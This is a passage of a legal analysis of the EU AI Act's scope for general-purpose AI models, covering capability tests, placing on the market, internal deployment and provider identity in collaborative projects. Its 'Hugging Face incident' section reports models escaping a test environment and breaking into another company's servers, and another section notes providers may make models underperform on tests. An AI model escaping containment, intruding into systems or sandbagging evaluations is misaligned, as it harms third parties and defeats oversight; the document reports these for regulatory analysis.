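- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** understanding meaning and expressing ideas.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples, instructions or demonstrations.
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** working with numbers and rules to reach new conclusions.

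They concede that other selections would be defensible. For example, they leave out sensorimotor interaction because many demanding tasks do not involve the physical world.

The first step is to exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. The remaining models answer questions from ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a test battery of more than 16,000 questions drawn from existing benchmarks. A language model has already used written rubrics to rate how much of each ability every question demands. For example, a question might demand little attention but a lot of logic.

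To score a model on logic, the evaluator calculates how often it succeeds on questions at each level of logical demand. The evaluator discards any question that demands more of another ability than of logic, because the model might fail it for lack of that other ability. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model can work in several forms, such as text and speech, its best result counts. The ratings seem to capture something real, because predictors trained on them can predict fairly reliably which new questions a model will answer correctly.

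To combine the scores, an evaluator can either average them and compare the average with a threshold, or set a threshold for each domain and require the model to pass, say, three out of four. An arithmetic mean lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another, while geometric and harmonic means penalise low scores more.

Burden and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models. These are some of the arithmetic means:

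| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 |

The choice of average hardly changed the results, because most of the models each performed about equally well in every domain. The threshold had a large effect, with eight of the 15 models passing at 3.0, four at 4.0 and only o1 at 4.5. The number of domains a model had to pass also changed the result for several models near the threshold.

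Burden and colleagues do not recommend a fixed threshold, but they think 4.0 fits what regulators would expect of a "competent" model. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model this threshold captures, but it scores 3.90 in their own table. Llama 3.1 405B would also fall below 4.0. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 4.0 would exempt a model well above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Even a threshold of 3.0 would exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT when lawmakers were negotiating Chapter V. A threshold that matched the Act's intended scope would have to be much lower than any in this range.

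The scores show that parameter count is a poor guide to ability. The two smallest models in the table are similar in size, but their scores are far apart, and the distilled one scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Burden and colleagues also plot ability against compute, on an axis labelled from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, but by their own formula a 405-billion-parameter model would pass 10^22 FLOP after training on about 4 billion tokens. Their compute figures are almost certainly far too low, so the plot cannot show whether 10^23 FLOP is a sensible threshold.

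The method has practical problems too. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the levels against people, so that one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. The results would also depend on whether the comparison group was experts or the general public. Test questions can leak into training data and inflate a model's score. A provider that wants to avoid the duties also has a reason to make its model underperform. Finally, the provider would have to finish training before it could run the test.

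All 15 models in the trial were language models, which are mostly easy to classify. A better test would be most useful for music, image and scientific models, which the trial did not include.

### How many tasks, and how well

Neither the Act nor the Commission specifies how many tasks count as "a wide range". A number would be of little use, because the count depends on how finely one divides tasks. Transcribing speech, for example, could be one task, or a hundred if each language counts separately. Burden and colleagues note that "task" and "wide range" have to be defined together, and they use broad domains instead of counting tasks.

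The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile on this point. It accepts that generating images from text can involve a wide range of tasks, because the images can serve so many purposes. But it treats generating music from text as a narrow set of tasks, although music can be a film score, an advertising jingle or a lullaby, and Recital 99 lists audio as a kind of flexible content. The difference may be that pictures, such as diagrams and maps, can carry information in a way that music mostly does not. The Commission does not make that argument, so the provider of a large music model has only the example to rely on.

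"Competently" is just as open to interpretation. The only hint of a minimum standard is in the sound-effects example, where the model's speech is poor because it does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. Competence could mean doing a task as well as an ordinary person, well enough for paying customers, or nearly as well as the best current models. Under the last reading, older models would stop being general-purpose as newer ones improved. The Act's wording counts against that reading, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models but includes no such comparison in Article 3(63). If the standard is fixed, developers will be able to meet the definition with smaller and cheaper models over time, more of which will fall below 10^23 FLOP.

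Scientific models are the least certain case. The weather and physics example covers a model with one narrow use, but some biology and chemistry models can do several things, such as predicting a molecule's structure, estimating its properties and designing new molecules. Many of them, including the protein model ESM3, work with sequences written as strings of letters. The Commission counts code as text but does not mention protein or DNA sequences. It singles out language because models use it to communicate and reason. That reason does not apply well to a string of amino acids, so these models probably do not meet the criterion.

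They could still qualify under the exception if their tasks are distinct enough, but it is unclear whether a dozen tasks within biochemistry count as "a wide range". Burden and colleagues' method would not help much, because it excludes models that cannot take flexible instructions and tests the rest on general reasoning. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk, so a model that is too specialised stays outside Chapter V, including its heavier duties for systemic-risk models, even if it could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

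## Whether a model has been placed on the EU market

The duties in Chapter V apply to a general-purpose AI model only once someone has placed it on the EU market. The company in the running example could finish training its 30-billion-parameter model and leave it on a server without taking on any of these duties. It is harder to say when a model has been placed on the market, because it can reach people in the EU inside another company's product, and it can affect them without anyone supplying it to them.

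### Supply and first supply

Article 3(9) of the Act defines placing a model on the EU market as making it available there for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the company charges nothing.

A company therefore places each model on the market only once. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, Version 2 in the running example is the same model as Version 1, so the company placed both on the market on the day it released Version 1.

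The European Commission reads "supply" broadly. A company places a model on the market if it is the first to do any of these things in the EU:

- include the model in a software library or package
- offer it through an API, a connection that lets customers' programs send it requests
- upload it to a public repository for download
- hand over a physical copy
- offer it through a cloud service
- copy it onto a customer's own machines
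- build it into a chatbot on a website, or into a mobile app

Customers who use a model through an API or a chatbot never hold a copy of it. The Commission also lists some internal uses, which are much more contentious.

For everything else, the Commission refers companies to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the relevant passages, including one under which supplying a product counts only if the product is intended for end use on the Union market. This may help a developer whose website is merely reachable from Europe, but not one that lets European customers open accounts.

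### When a free release is commercial

A company cannot avoid the rules by giving its model away. But supplying a model outside any commercial activity doesn't count as placing it on the market, however many people download it. The Act doesn't define "commercial activity", but the Blue Guide describes it as providing goods in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can also meet that description, depending on how regularly they supply products, what the products are like and what the supplier intends.

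A company that posts free weights to attract customers to its paid hosting is clearly acting commercially. A university group that publishes a single model alongside a paper probably isn't. A donor-funded institute that releases a new model every year, with documentation written for businesses, could be judged commercial or non-commercial.

Commercial activity is different from monetisation, which the European Commission uses to decide who gets the open-source exemptions. A company can release a model without monetising it and still be acting commercially. Such a company may be exempt from the documentation duties, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. A university acting non-commercially would have none of these duties, because it would not have placed the model on the market.

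*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis of the basic duties, lists non-commercial models among the problems of scope that could create loopholes. If a business builds a paid product on a university's free model, then on a strict reading the model has no provider, because the university did not supply it commercially and the business neither developed it nor had it developed. The Commission's guidelines do not address this case.

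### Supply from outside the EU

The Commission has rules for commercial supply chains in which an upstream company supplies a model and a downstream company builds it into a system. If the upstream company first supplies the model inside the EU, it places the model on the market and is the provider. If it first supplies the model outside the EU, the model counts as placed on the EU market once the downstream company places its system on the EU market or puts it into service there.

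The upstream company is still the provider in that case, unless it has excluded distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems intended for the EU. If it does, the downstream company becomes the provider.

Suppose the company in the running example is Canadian:

| What happens | Is the model on the EU market? | Provider |
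|---|---|---|
| The company opens its API to customers in Spain | Yes, from that day | The company |
| It supplies the model to a Canadian app maker that sells only in Canada | No | Nobody |
| The app maker launches in Spain, and the contract doesn't mention the EU | Yes, from the launch | The company |
| The app maker launches in Spain although the contract clearly rules out the EU | Yes, from the launch | The app maker |

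In the third case, the customer's decision makes the company a provider, possibly without the company knowing. The company should also have appointed a representative in the EU before the launch. A developer outside the EU that supplies models to other businesses therefore has to prepare to comply or put an exclusion in its contracts.

The app maker in the fourth case is worse off, because it has to document the training of a model it did not train and summarise data it has probably never seen. It can also reasonably object that it is not a provider, since under Article 3(3) a provider develops a model or has it developed, and the app maker did neither. The Commission justifies its position by saying that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act, which is a good policy reason but does not change the definition.

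### Licences that exclude the EU

Developers have already written exclusions of this kind, and some would work better than others. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. This restriction did not apply to end users of products that contain the models, so an American company could build one into an app and sell the app in France. Because Meta did not exclude systems intended for the EU, it would probably still be the provider under the Commission's test.

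Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models goes further. It does not apply in the EU, and it forbids licensees to use or distribute the models or their output outside the licensed territory. This comes close to the exclusion the Commission describes. A business that used a Hunyuan model in a European product would breach the licence and probably become the model's provider.

Even Tencent's wording may not keep a model off the EU market. Both companies put their weights on public repositories, and the Commission counts uploading a model for download on the Union market as placing it on that market. The Commission wrote the exclusion rule for models first supplied outside the EU, and does not say whether a licence term is enough when people in the EU can still download the files. The Blue Guide's emphasis on the intended market favours the developer, but blocking downloads by users in the EU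 would be safer.

The Commission does not regard a licence as free and open-source if it restricts who may use the model, except through narrow safety terms. A developer that excludes the EU would therefore probably have to meet the full documentation duties if its model turned out to be on the EU market anyway.

### Models used only inside a company

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum by the safety organisation he works for, defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. The uses range from drafting emails to designing and training the company's next model. Several parts of the Act bear on whether such a model is in scope:

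| Provision | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Models and systems that someone developed specifically for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service |
| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market |
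| Recital 97 | A company's own model, if it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights |

The European Commission's guidelines apply the last of these in reverse. Under them, a company places a model on the market when it uses the model in an internal process that is essential to what it supplies to third parties or that affects the rights of people in the EU. This does not strictly follow from the recital, because an exemption for harmless internal uses does not show that every other internal use amounts to supplying the model on a market. But the Commission will enforce the Act on this basis.

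If the company in the running example uses its model to screen job applicants in Germany, it affects the applicants' rights. If it uses the model to filter harmful requests to a chatbot it sells in the EU, the filtering is arguably essential to the chatbot. Using the model to summarise staff meetings would normally neither affect people's rights nor be essential to a product.

The Commission has not defined "essential", so it is unclear whether a model used only to help build another model has been placed on the EU market. Suppose the company uses the 400-billion-parameter teacher described earlier to train a smaller student model, and sells only the student. The teacher is on the EU market too if "essential" covers any process without which the product could not have existed. It is not if "essential" covers only processes without which the service would stop, because the student no longer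 needs the teacher after training. The same question arises for an AI agent that writes the training code for its successor.

### The case for covering them

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models may fall under the Act even if their developers never release them. She considers this question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves without human help.

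Pistillo, who sets out the legal argument in most detail, considers a very broad reading of "placing on the market". The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business, and a laboratory's internal use would meet that definition. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words. It would also erase most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate events.

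He finds another route more persuasive:

1. A laboratory that uses a model for serious work builds it into a system, with an interface, tools and permissions.
2. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union.
3. Under Recital 97, a company that integrates its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.

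The same recital exempts purely internal processes. But under the sentence that follows the exemption in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. If "always" overrides the exemption, internal models with systemic risk are in scope even when less capable ones are not.

Pistillo also addresses the research exclusion in Article 2(6). It covers only models developed and used *solely* for *scientific* research, and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. He distinguishes the two using REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. Under REACH, scaling up a production process is product-oriented research.

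For AI, he would exempt work such as training small models with deliberate flaws to study them, but not work that improves the capabilities of a company's products or its training methods. A model that builds its successor is doing the latter kind of work.

There is also a practical argument for covering internal models. They are often a company's most capable, and the code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If the Act covers only released models, signatories must test those models for that ability but not the internal models they use to automate research.

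### The case against

The main argument against treating a model used only internally as placed on the market is the text of Article 2(1)(a). It covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A laboratory that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone, so it is hard to call this a supply "on the Union market".

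Pistillo's preferred route avoids this problem only by relying on a recital. Recitals can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and Pistillo uses this principle against Recital 109, which would excuse people who merely use a model for scientific research. The same principle weakens his own argument, because Article 3(10) requires that a model be supplied, and the third step would count a model as placed on the market when nobody has supplied it. The sentence about systemic-risk models is also weak support, because its "relevant" obligations may simply be those that apply after release.

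The comparison with chemicals is not decisive either. Pistillo notes that scientific research is a broad category under the EU's data protection regulation and includes technological development and privately funded work. Much of what an AI laboratory does would count as research under that approach. The one-tonne-a-year threshold for chemicals also has no obvious equivalent for models.

Even if Pistillo is right, a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service under Article 3(11) only if the use is *in the Union*, and he concedes that the meaning of this phrase is unclear. An American laboratory might be covered if its engineers in Dublin use an internal coding agent, but probably isn't if only its staff in California use it. Article 2(1)(c) applies the Act to some foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output, but it concerns systems, not models.

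*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies ambiguous scope as one of three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight in the EU and the United States. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, avoids some of this ambiguity by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

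The rules probably don't cover a model that a few researchers study in a laboratory. They arguably do cover an internal model that a company's European staff use every day to build its products, particularly under the Commission's clause on essential processes.

### The Hugging Face incident

This question became a practical one in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the models ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. OpenAI staff had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised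 another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI attributed the attack to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that carried out most of it. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by CyberScoop, the internal model was "not intended for public use" and only a small number of staff used it for research. As The Next Web points out, the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents depends on whether a model has been placed on the market, and OpenAI never released this one.

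The attack did not place anything on the market, since breaking into a company does not supply it with a model. Article 2(8) does not exclude real-world testing from the Act, but the attack probably does not count as such testing, because the Act uses the term for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, not for an escape from a laboratory.

The Commission has better arguments. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident, although developers might not have to report future ones. The paper notes that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is one possible basis for the duty to report. If OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market, it had to report the model's part in the attack, whether or not the other model was also on the market.

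The internal model could also count as placed on the market under the lifecycle rule. If OpenAI built it on the same base network as a model it already sold in the EU, the two are legally one model, which OpenAI placed on the market long before the incident. OpenAI described the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish whether they share a base. A provider's unreleased versions may therefore be in scope more often than the debate about internal deployment suggests. The lifecycle rule would not cover a model from a new pre-training run, which is likely to be more capable.

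The AI Office has since asked OpenAI for information. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Luca Bertuzzi asks whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. According to a summary of his report, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office also questioned Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. It sent the requests because it found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The requests do not settle the dispute, because the AI Office can question both companies about the models they sell whether or not the Act covers the incidents.

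In Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese commentary on unreleased models, Zhang Ying blames the gap on lawmakers who thought of a model as a finished product. She expects legislators to create a "quasi-provider" category with duties during training and testing. She writes that some American states have moved in that direction (Illinois, for example, names development as a trigger for its rules), but that their main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

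### Notifying the Commission before there is a product

The duty to notify the Commission about a systemic-risk model seems to conflict with this, because it can arise before training has started. Nobody has placed the model on the market then, so strictly speaking it has no provider.

The European Commission resolves the conflict by looking at the developer's plans. In its FAQ, it tells providers to notify it of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that intends to sell its model in the EU must therefore notify early, and its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks also covers development before release. Pistillo separates these early duties, which concern models on their way to the market, from the question of whether the Act covers models that will never be placed on it.

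On this reading, a developer that plans to keep its model in-house, or to sell it only outside the EU, does not have to notify anyone unless its internal use counts as placing the model on the market. The Commission may therefore not know the model exists.

The rules are less certain for a developer that has not decided whether to release its model in the EU. The Commission judges compute by what the developer can reasonably foresee. It could sensibly judge release the same way, though it has not said that it will. Under that test, a company that has sold all its previous models in the EU would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee selling the next one there.

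There is also no clear deadline for a developer that decides to release a model it had planned not to release. The two-week notification period depends on compute, so it may have ended long before that decision. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

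## Who the provider is when several parties develop a model

Once a model is on the EU market, the Act puts every duty in Chapter V on its provider. If one company built and released the model, that company is the provider. The provider is harder to identify when a university designs the model, a start-up pays for it, a public computing centre trains it and volunteers collect the data.

A party that helps to make a general-purpose model is either its provider, with all the duties that apply to the model, or has no duties under Chapter V. It can't be an importer or distributor of the model, because the Act's definitions of those roles, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated text, cover only AI systems. The only other party with duties under Chapter V is the representative that a provider outside the EU appoints to act on its behalf.

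### The parts of Article 3(3)

Under Article 3(3), a provider is "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that meets three conditions:

- It develops the model or has it developed.
- It places the model on the market.
- It does so under its own name or trademark.

The first condition is broad. Writing the training code clearly counts as development, but the Act does not specify whether cleaning the data or keeping the machines running does too. Fewer parties meet the second condition, because a model is placed on the market only once, when it is first supplied commercially. The party that meets the third condition is normally the one whose product the public takes the model to be.

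The condition about names has received little attention. The EU AI Office left it out when quoting the definition of a provider in its April 2025 draft of the guidelines. The European Commission restored it in the final text, but none of the examples of providers there mentions a name. This is unfortunate, because the name on a model is often the only one of the three conditions that an outsider can check.

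The Commission's simple cases are these:

| Situation | Provider |
|---|---|
| A develops a model and places it on the market | A |
| B develops a model on A's behalf, and A places it on the market | A |
| A develops a model and uploads it to a repository that C hosts | A |

The repository case is easy. C has not developed anything, and the model carries A's name.

When company A commissions a model from company B, it can be hard to tell which of them is the provider. B hands the finished weights to A, and elsewhere in the guidelines the Commission treats a developer that first supplies its model to another company in the EU as the provider. Whether A is the provider instead must depend on the words "on its behalf". If A orders a model, sets the specification and pays for the training, B has delivered a service and A is the provider. If B builds a model for many customers, and A licenses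 and renames it, A has not had anything developed, so B is the provider even though the public sees only A's name.

Many contracts fall between these two. A might pay half the cost while B keeps the weights and the right to sell them to others. The Commission gives no test for such cases. The best evidence of who the provider is would probably be who decided to have the model built, who owns the weights and who can block a release.

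### Consortia and coordinators

If a consortium has different people or organisations develop a model for it and places that model on the market, the European Commission considers that the provider is "usually the coordinator", though it might be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. Its wording hardly changed between the draft and the final text. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the answer depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements". That is a sensible reading, although the Commission does not mention contracts in its example.

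The rule gives the Commission a single party to contact, usually a legal entity with a bank account. But the Commission does not define "coordinator". Under the EU's standard grant agreement for funded projects, the coordinator deals with the funding body, submits the reports and passes on the payments, while all the partners are jointly responsible for the technical work. Such a coordinator may do no work on the model itself. In a volunteer project, the coordinator may be whoever organises the meetings.

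In large projects, the provider could often be the administrative coordinator, the scientific lead or the company that runs the training. The party that controls the release comes closest to the definition in Article 3(3), which covers releasing the model but not coordinating the project. A coordinator that neither published the model nor put its name on it could reasonably argue before the Court of Justice that it is not the provider, even if the guidelines treat it as one.

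If there is no coordinator, the consortium might be the provider even without legal personality, because the Act's list of who can be a provider ends with "or other body". The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the same list for a "controller", the party responsible for processing personal data. In *Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung* (2025), the Court accepted that national law could make an office without legal personality a controller, as long as the office could fulfil a controller's duties. An unincorporated consortium would often fail that condition because it cannot sign a contract or pay a fine. The Act does not say whether the Commission could collect a fine from the members instead.

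### Funders, computing centres and volunteers

A grant funder does not normally have a model developed for itself, because the recipients choose the work and keep the results. But a ministry does if it orders a national language model under a procurement contract and releases it under its own name. The definition of provider in Article 3(3) expressly includes public authorities.

A computing centre that only supplies machine time is not a provider, just as a commercial cloud company does not become one by renting out chips. The centre's status is less clear if its engineers also adapt the training code and its logo appears on the release. It has then helped develop the model and put its name on it, so whether it is a provider depends on whether it also took part in placing the model on the market.

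Individual volunteers could in principle be providers, since the definition covers natural persons. But someone who lends a graphics card or corrects training data does not place the finished model on the market. Recital 18 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, explicitly excludes people who contribute code to free and open-source software that is not under their responsibility. The AI Act contains nothing as explicit for models, though the definition of a provider in Article 3(3) should lead to the same result.

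The provider is harder to identify when one member releases the model alone. If a start-up in a consortium uploads the final weights under its own name a week before the official launch, to attract customers, it meets all three conditions, because it helped to develop the model, supplied it first and used its own name. On a strict reading, the start-up is the provider and the coordinator is not, since the official launch is no longer the first supply. Permission is not part of the definition, though the Commission might argue that a member cannot change who the provider is by acting without it.

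Releasing an early checkpoint, a partly trained version of the model saved during training, carries the same risk. If a consortium member posts a checkpoint halfway through the run in the course of its business, the upload appears to place the model on the market under the lifecycle rule, months before the consortium has prepared any documents.

### Whether a model can have two providers

Each of the European Commission's examples has a single provider, but the Commission doesn't say that there can be only one. The comparison with the GDPR gives some support both to the view that a model can have several providers and to the view that it can't.

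Under the GDPR, a controller may decide "alone or jointly with others", and Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree on who does what. The AI Act's definition of a provider lists the same persons and bodies but leaves out the words about acting jointly, and the Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 26. If lawmakers had wanted joint providers, they could have copied the GDPR's wording. But if two universities build a model together and release it in one step under both names, each meets every condition in Article 3(3) of the AI Act, and nothing in that article excuses one because the other also qualifies.

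The coordinator rule fits with EU product-safety law, which tends to make one party responsible for a product. Article 3(3) closely follows the EU's 2008 framework for product rules, which defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity under its "sole responsibility", so in practice companies that build a product together have to decide which of them will sign. The Commission's guidance on machinery similarly treats whoever assembles a production line from several companies' machines as the line's manufacturer.

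Product-liability law more readily holds several companies responsible. *Fennia v Philips* (2022) concerned a fire that started in a coffee machine made by a Philips subsidiary and sold under the Philips name. The Court held that a company counts as a producer if it puts its name on a product or lets someone else do so. Producers are jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

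This case matters to anyone who lends their logo to a model, because the EU's new product-liability directive covers software, including AI. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The case does not decide who is a provider under the AI Act, and the Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability law. A computing centre could therefore have no duties under Chapter V and still face a claim for damages over a commercial model that carries its name.

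Two parties that release a model together under both names are therefore probably both providers. One set of documents should satisfy the duties of both, so having two providers adds little work while they cooperate. The burden grows if one leaves, because the other then has to answer for work it may not have done.

### Four collaborative models

BLOOM, a language model from 2022, came from BigScience, a project with no legal existence. BigScience described itself on its website as neither a consortium nor an incorporated entity. The company Hugging Face started the project with GENCI and IDRIS, two French public supercomputing organisations, and more than a thousand researchers took part. The researchers trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and published it through a BigScience account on Hugging Face, with BigScience named as the developer. Training the model's 176 billion parameters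 on about 366 billion tokens took roughly 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models.

The AI Act did not exist then, and BigScience would have had a good argument that its work was non-commercial research. If a similar group made a commercial release today, Hugging Face would be the most likely provider. Starting and coordinating the project might make it the provider, though hosting the weights would not. If the group itself were the provider, the Commission would have nobody to fine.

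OpenEuroLLM has a much more formal structure. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres began the project in February 2025 to build open language models for Europe's languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-led it at the launch. The EU is paying 20.6 million euros of the 37.4 million euro budget, so the Commission is funding a project whose models it may later have to supervise.

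The coordinator rule makes Charles University the likely provider of anything the consortium releases in its own name. Whether that is fair depends on how much control the university has over the training and the release. The maximum fine is at least 15 million euros, which is 40% of the project's budget. The other 19 partners would have no duties under Chapter V unless they were also providers.

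Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, is the best example of joint branding. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which is a unit of ETH Zurich, so only two separate institutions were involved. They published the weights through a shared account and, in the terms on the download page at release, asked users to indemnify both universities against third-party claims. They also published a summary of the training data and a document on the code of practice, both written for the EU rules.

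Neither of the two universities that developed Apertus is obviously the coordinator. Both released it under that name and sought protection from claims, so if the release was commercial, both are probably providers. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

The decentralised run is the simplest of the four. In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using machines from 30 independent contributors on three continents. Prime Intellect is the only plausible provider, because it wrote the training software, organised the run and published the result under its own name, while the contributors only supplied machines. The model took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, slightly too little to meet the Commission's criterion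 for general-purpose models. The provider would be much harder to identify in a larger run where nobody organised the work or controlled the release.

### The running example under three agreements

Now suppose that a university, a start-up and a public computing centre, all in the EU, train the 30-billion-parameter model together. The same people could do the same work on the same machines under any of these agreements:

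| Agreement | What the parties do | Likely provider |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The start-up sets the specification, pays the university to train the model, rents the centre's machines and sells access under its own name | The start-up |
| Coordinated project | The three form an unincorporated consortium, and the university coordinates it and publishes the weights under the project's name | The university |
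| Joint release | All three put their names on the model and any of them may release it; the start-up opens a paid API in March and the university uploads the weights in May | The start-up, and possibly all three |

Under the commission agreement, the university does most of the technical work but has no provider duties. It should not release the model itself, for example as a download with a research paper, before the start-up does.

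In the coordinated project, the university might rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models developed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. That purpose would be very hard to argue when a start-up has joined the project to build products on the model. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide on Hugging Face, describes the exclusion more generously than the Act does, extending it to development "primarily aimed at" releasing a scientific artifact. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers not to assume that they are exempt, and advises them to check first whether the Act regulates the system or model they are working with.

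The joint release is the worst of the three agreements. The start-up made the first supply, so it is a provider on almost any reading. If the agreement allowed it to open the API on behalf of the whole group, the Commission could say that all three placed the model on the market together. The computing centre would then risk having a provider's duties because it added its logo, although it did no more work than under the other agreements.

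### What open-source release removes

Many collaborative projects plan to publish their weights freely, partly because the Act then asks less of them. If the model meets the conditions, these duties fall away:

- the technical documentation for the AI Office under Article 53(1)(a)
- the documentation for companies that build on the model under Article 53(1)(b)
- the EU representative under Article 54, if the provider is outside the EU

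The last of these relieves the Swiss universities behind Apertus of a real burden. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission explains that publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. The Commission's template for the summary is mandatory for open-source releases too.

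This division suits a single developer better than a consortium. A coordinator can usually describe the network's architecture without much help, but it can summarise the training data and show that the project respected rights holders' opt-outs only if every partner that collected data kept proper records.

To qualify for the relief, the provider must also publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. Under the guidelines, the usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limits, and the technical means of building it into a system.

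### What forfeits the relief

The relief applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must also not monetise the model, and the Commission counts more than charging a price as monetisation.

| Subject | Compatible with the relief | Forfeits the relief |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any use, with narrow and proportionate safety limits | Research-only or non-commercial use |
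| Size of user | The same terms for everyone | A separate licence above a certain number of users |
| Redistribution | Crediting the developer, or passing on the same terms | A ban on sharing the model |
| Access | Checking users' identity for security | Unfair discrimination, for example by country of origin |
| Support | Optional paid services and premium versions | Services that users have to buy to get or run the model |
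| Hosting | Paid hosting next to a free download | Access only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded platform |
| Dual licensing | None | Free for academics, paid for companies |
| Personal data | Processing strictly for the model's security, without financial gain | Any other processing of personal data as a condition of access |

*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says that standard licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT probably qualify for the open-source relief. Apertus and INTELLECT-1 use Apache 2.0. BLOOM's licence is a harder case because it prohibits a fixed list of uses, including giving medical advice and certain uses in law enforcement. The Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate and address a significant risk, so some of BLOOM's restrictions would probably pass. A flat ban on medical advice might not, since it also covers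 harmless uses. A consortium that wants the relief would be safer using a standard licence than writing an ethical one of its own.

In its draft, the EU AI Office proposed that a model's associated services should also be free, which would have ruled out the usual open-source business of giving away software and selling support. In the final text, the Commission allows optional paid support. It also disregards monetisation between microenterprises, which are companies with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than 2 million euros.

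The final guidelines are stricter than the draft on personal data. The draft would have let providers use it to improve security, compatibility and interoperability, but the final version allows only security. Research groups often ask people to enter their name and employer before downloading a model, so that they can show funders who is using it. Under the Commission's reading, they could lose the exemption by doing this, even though nobody pays anything.

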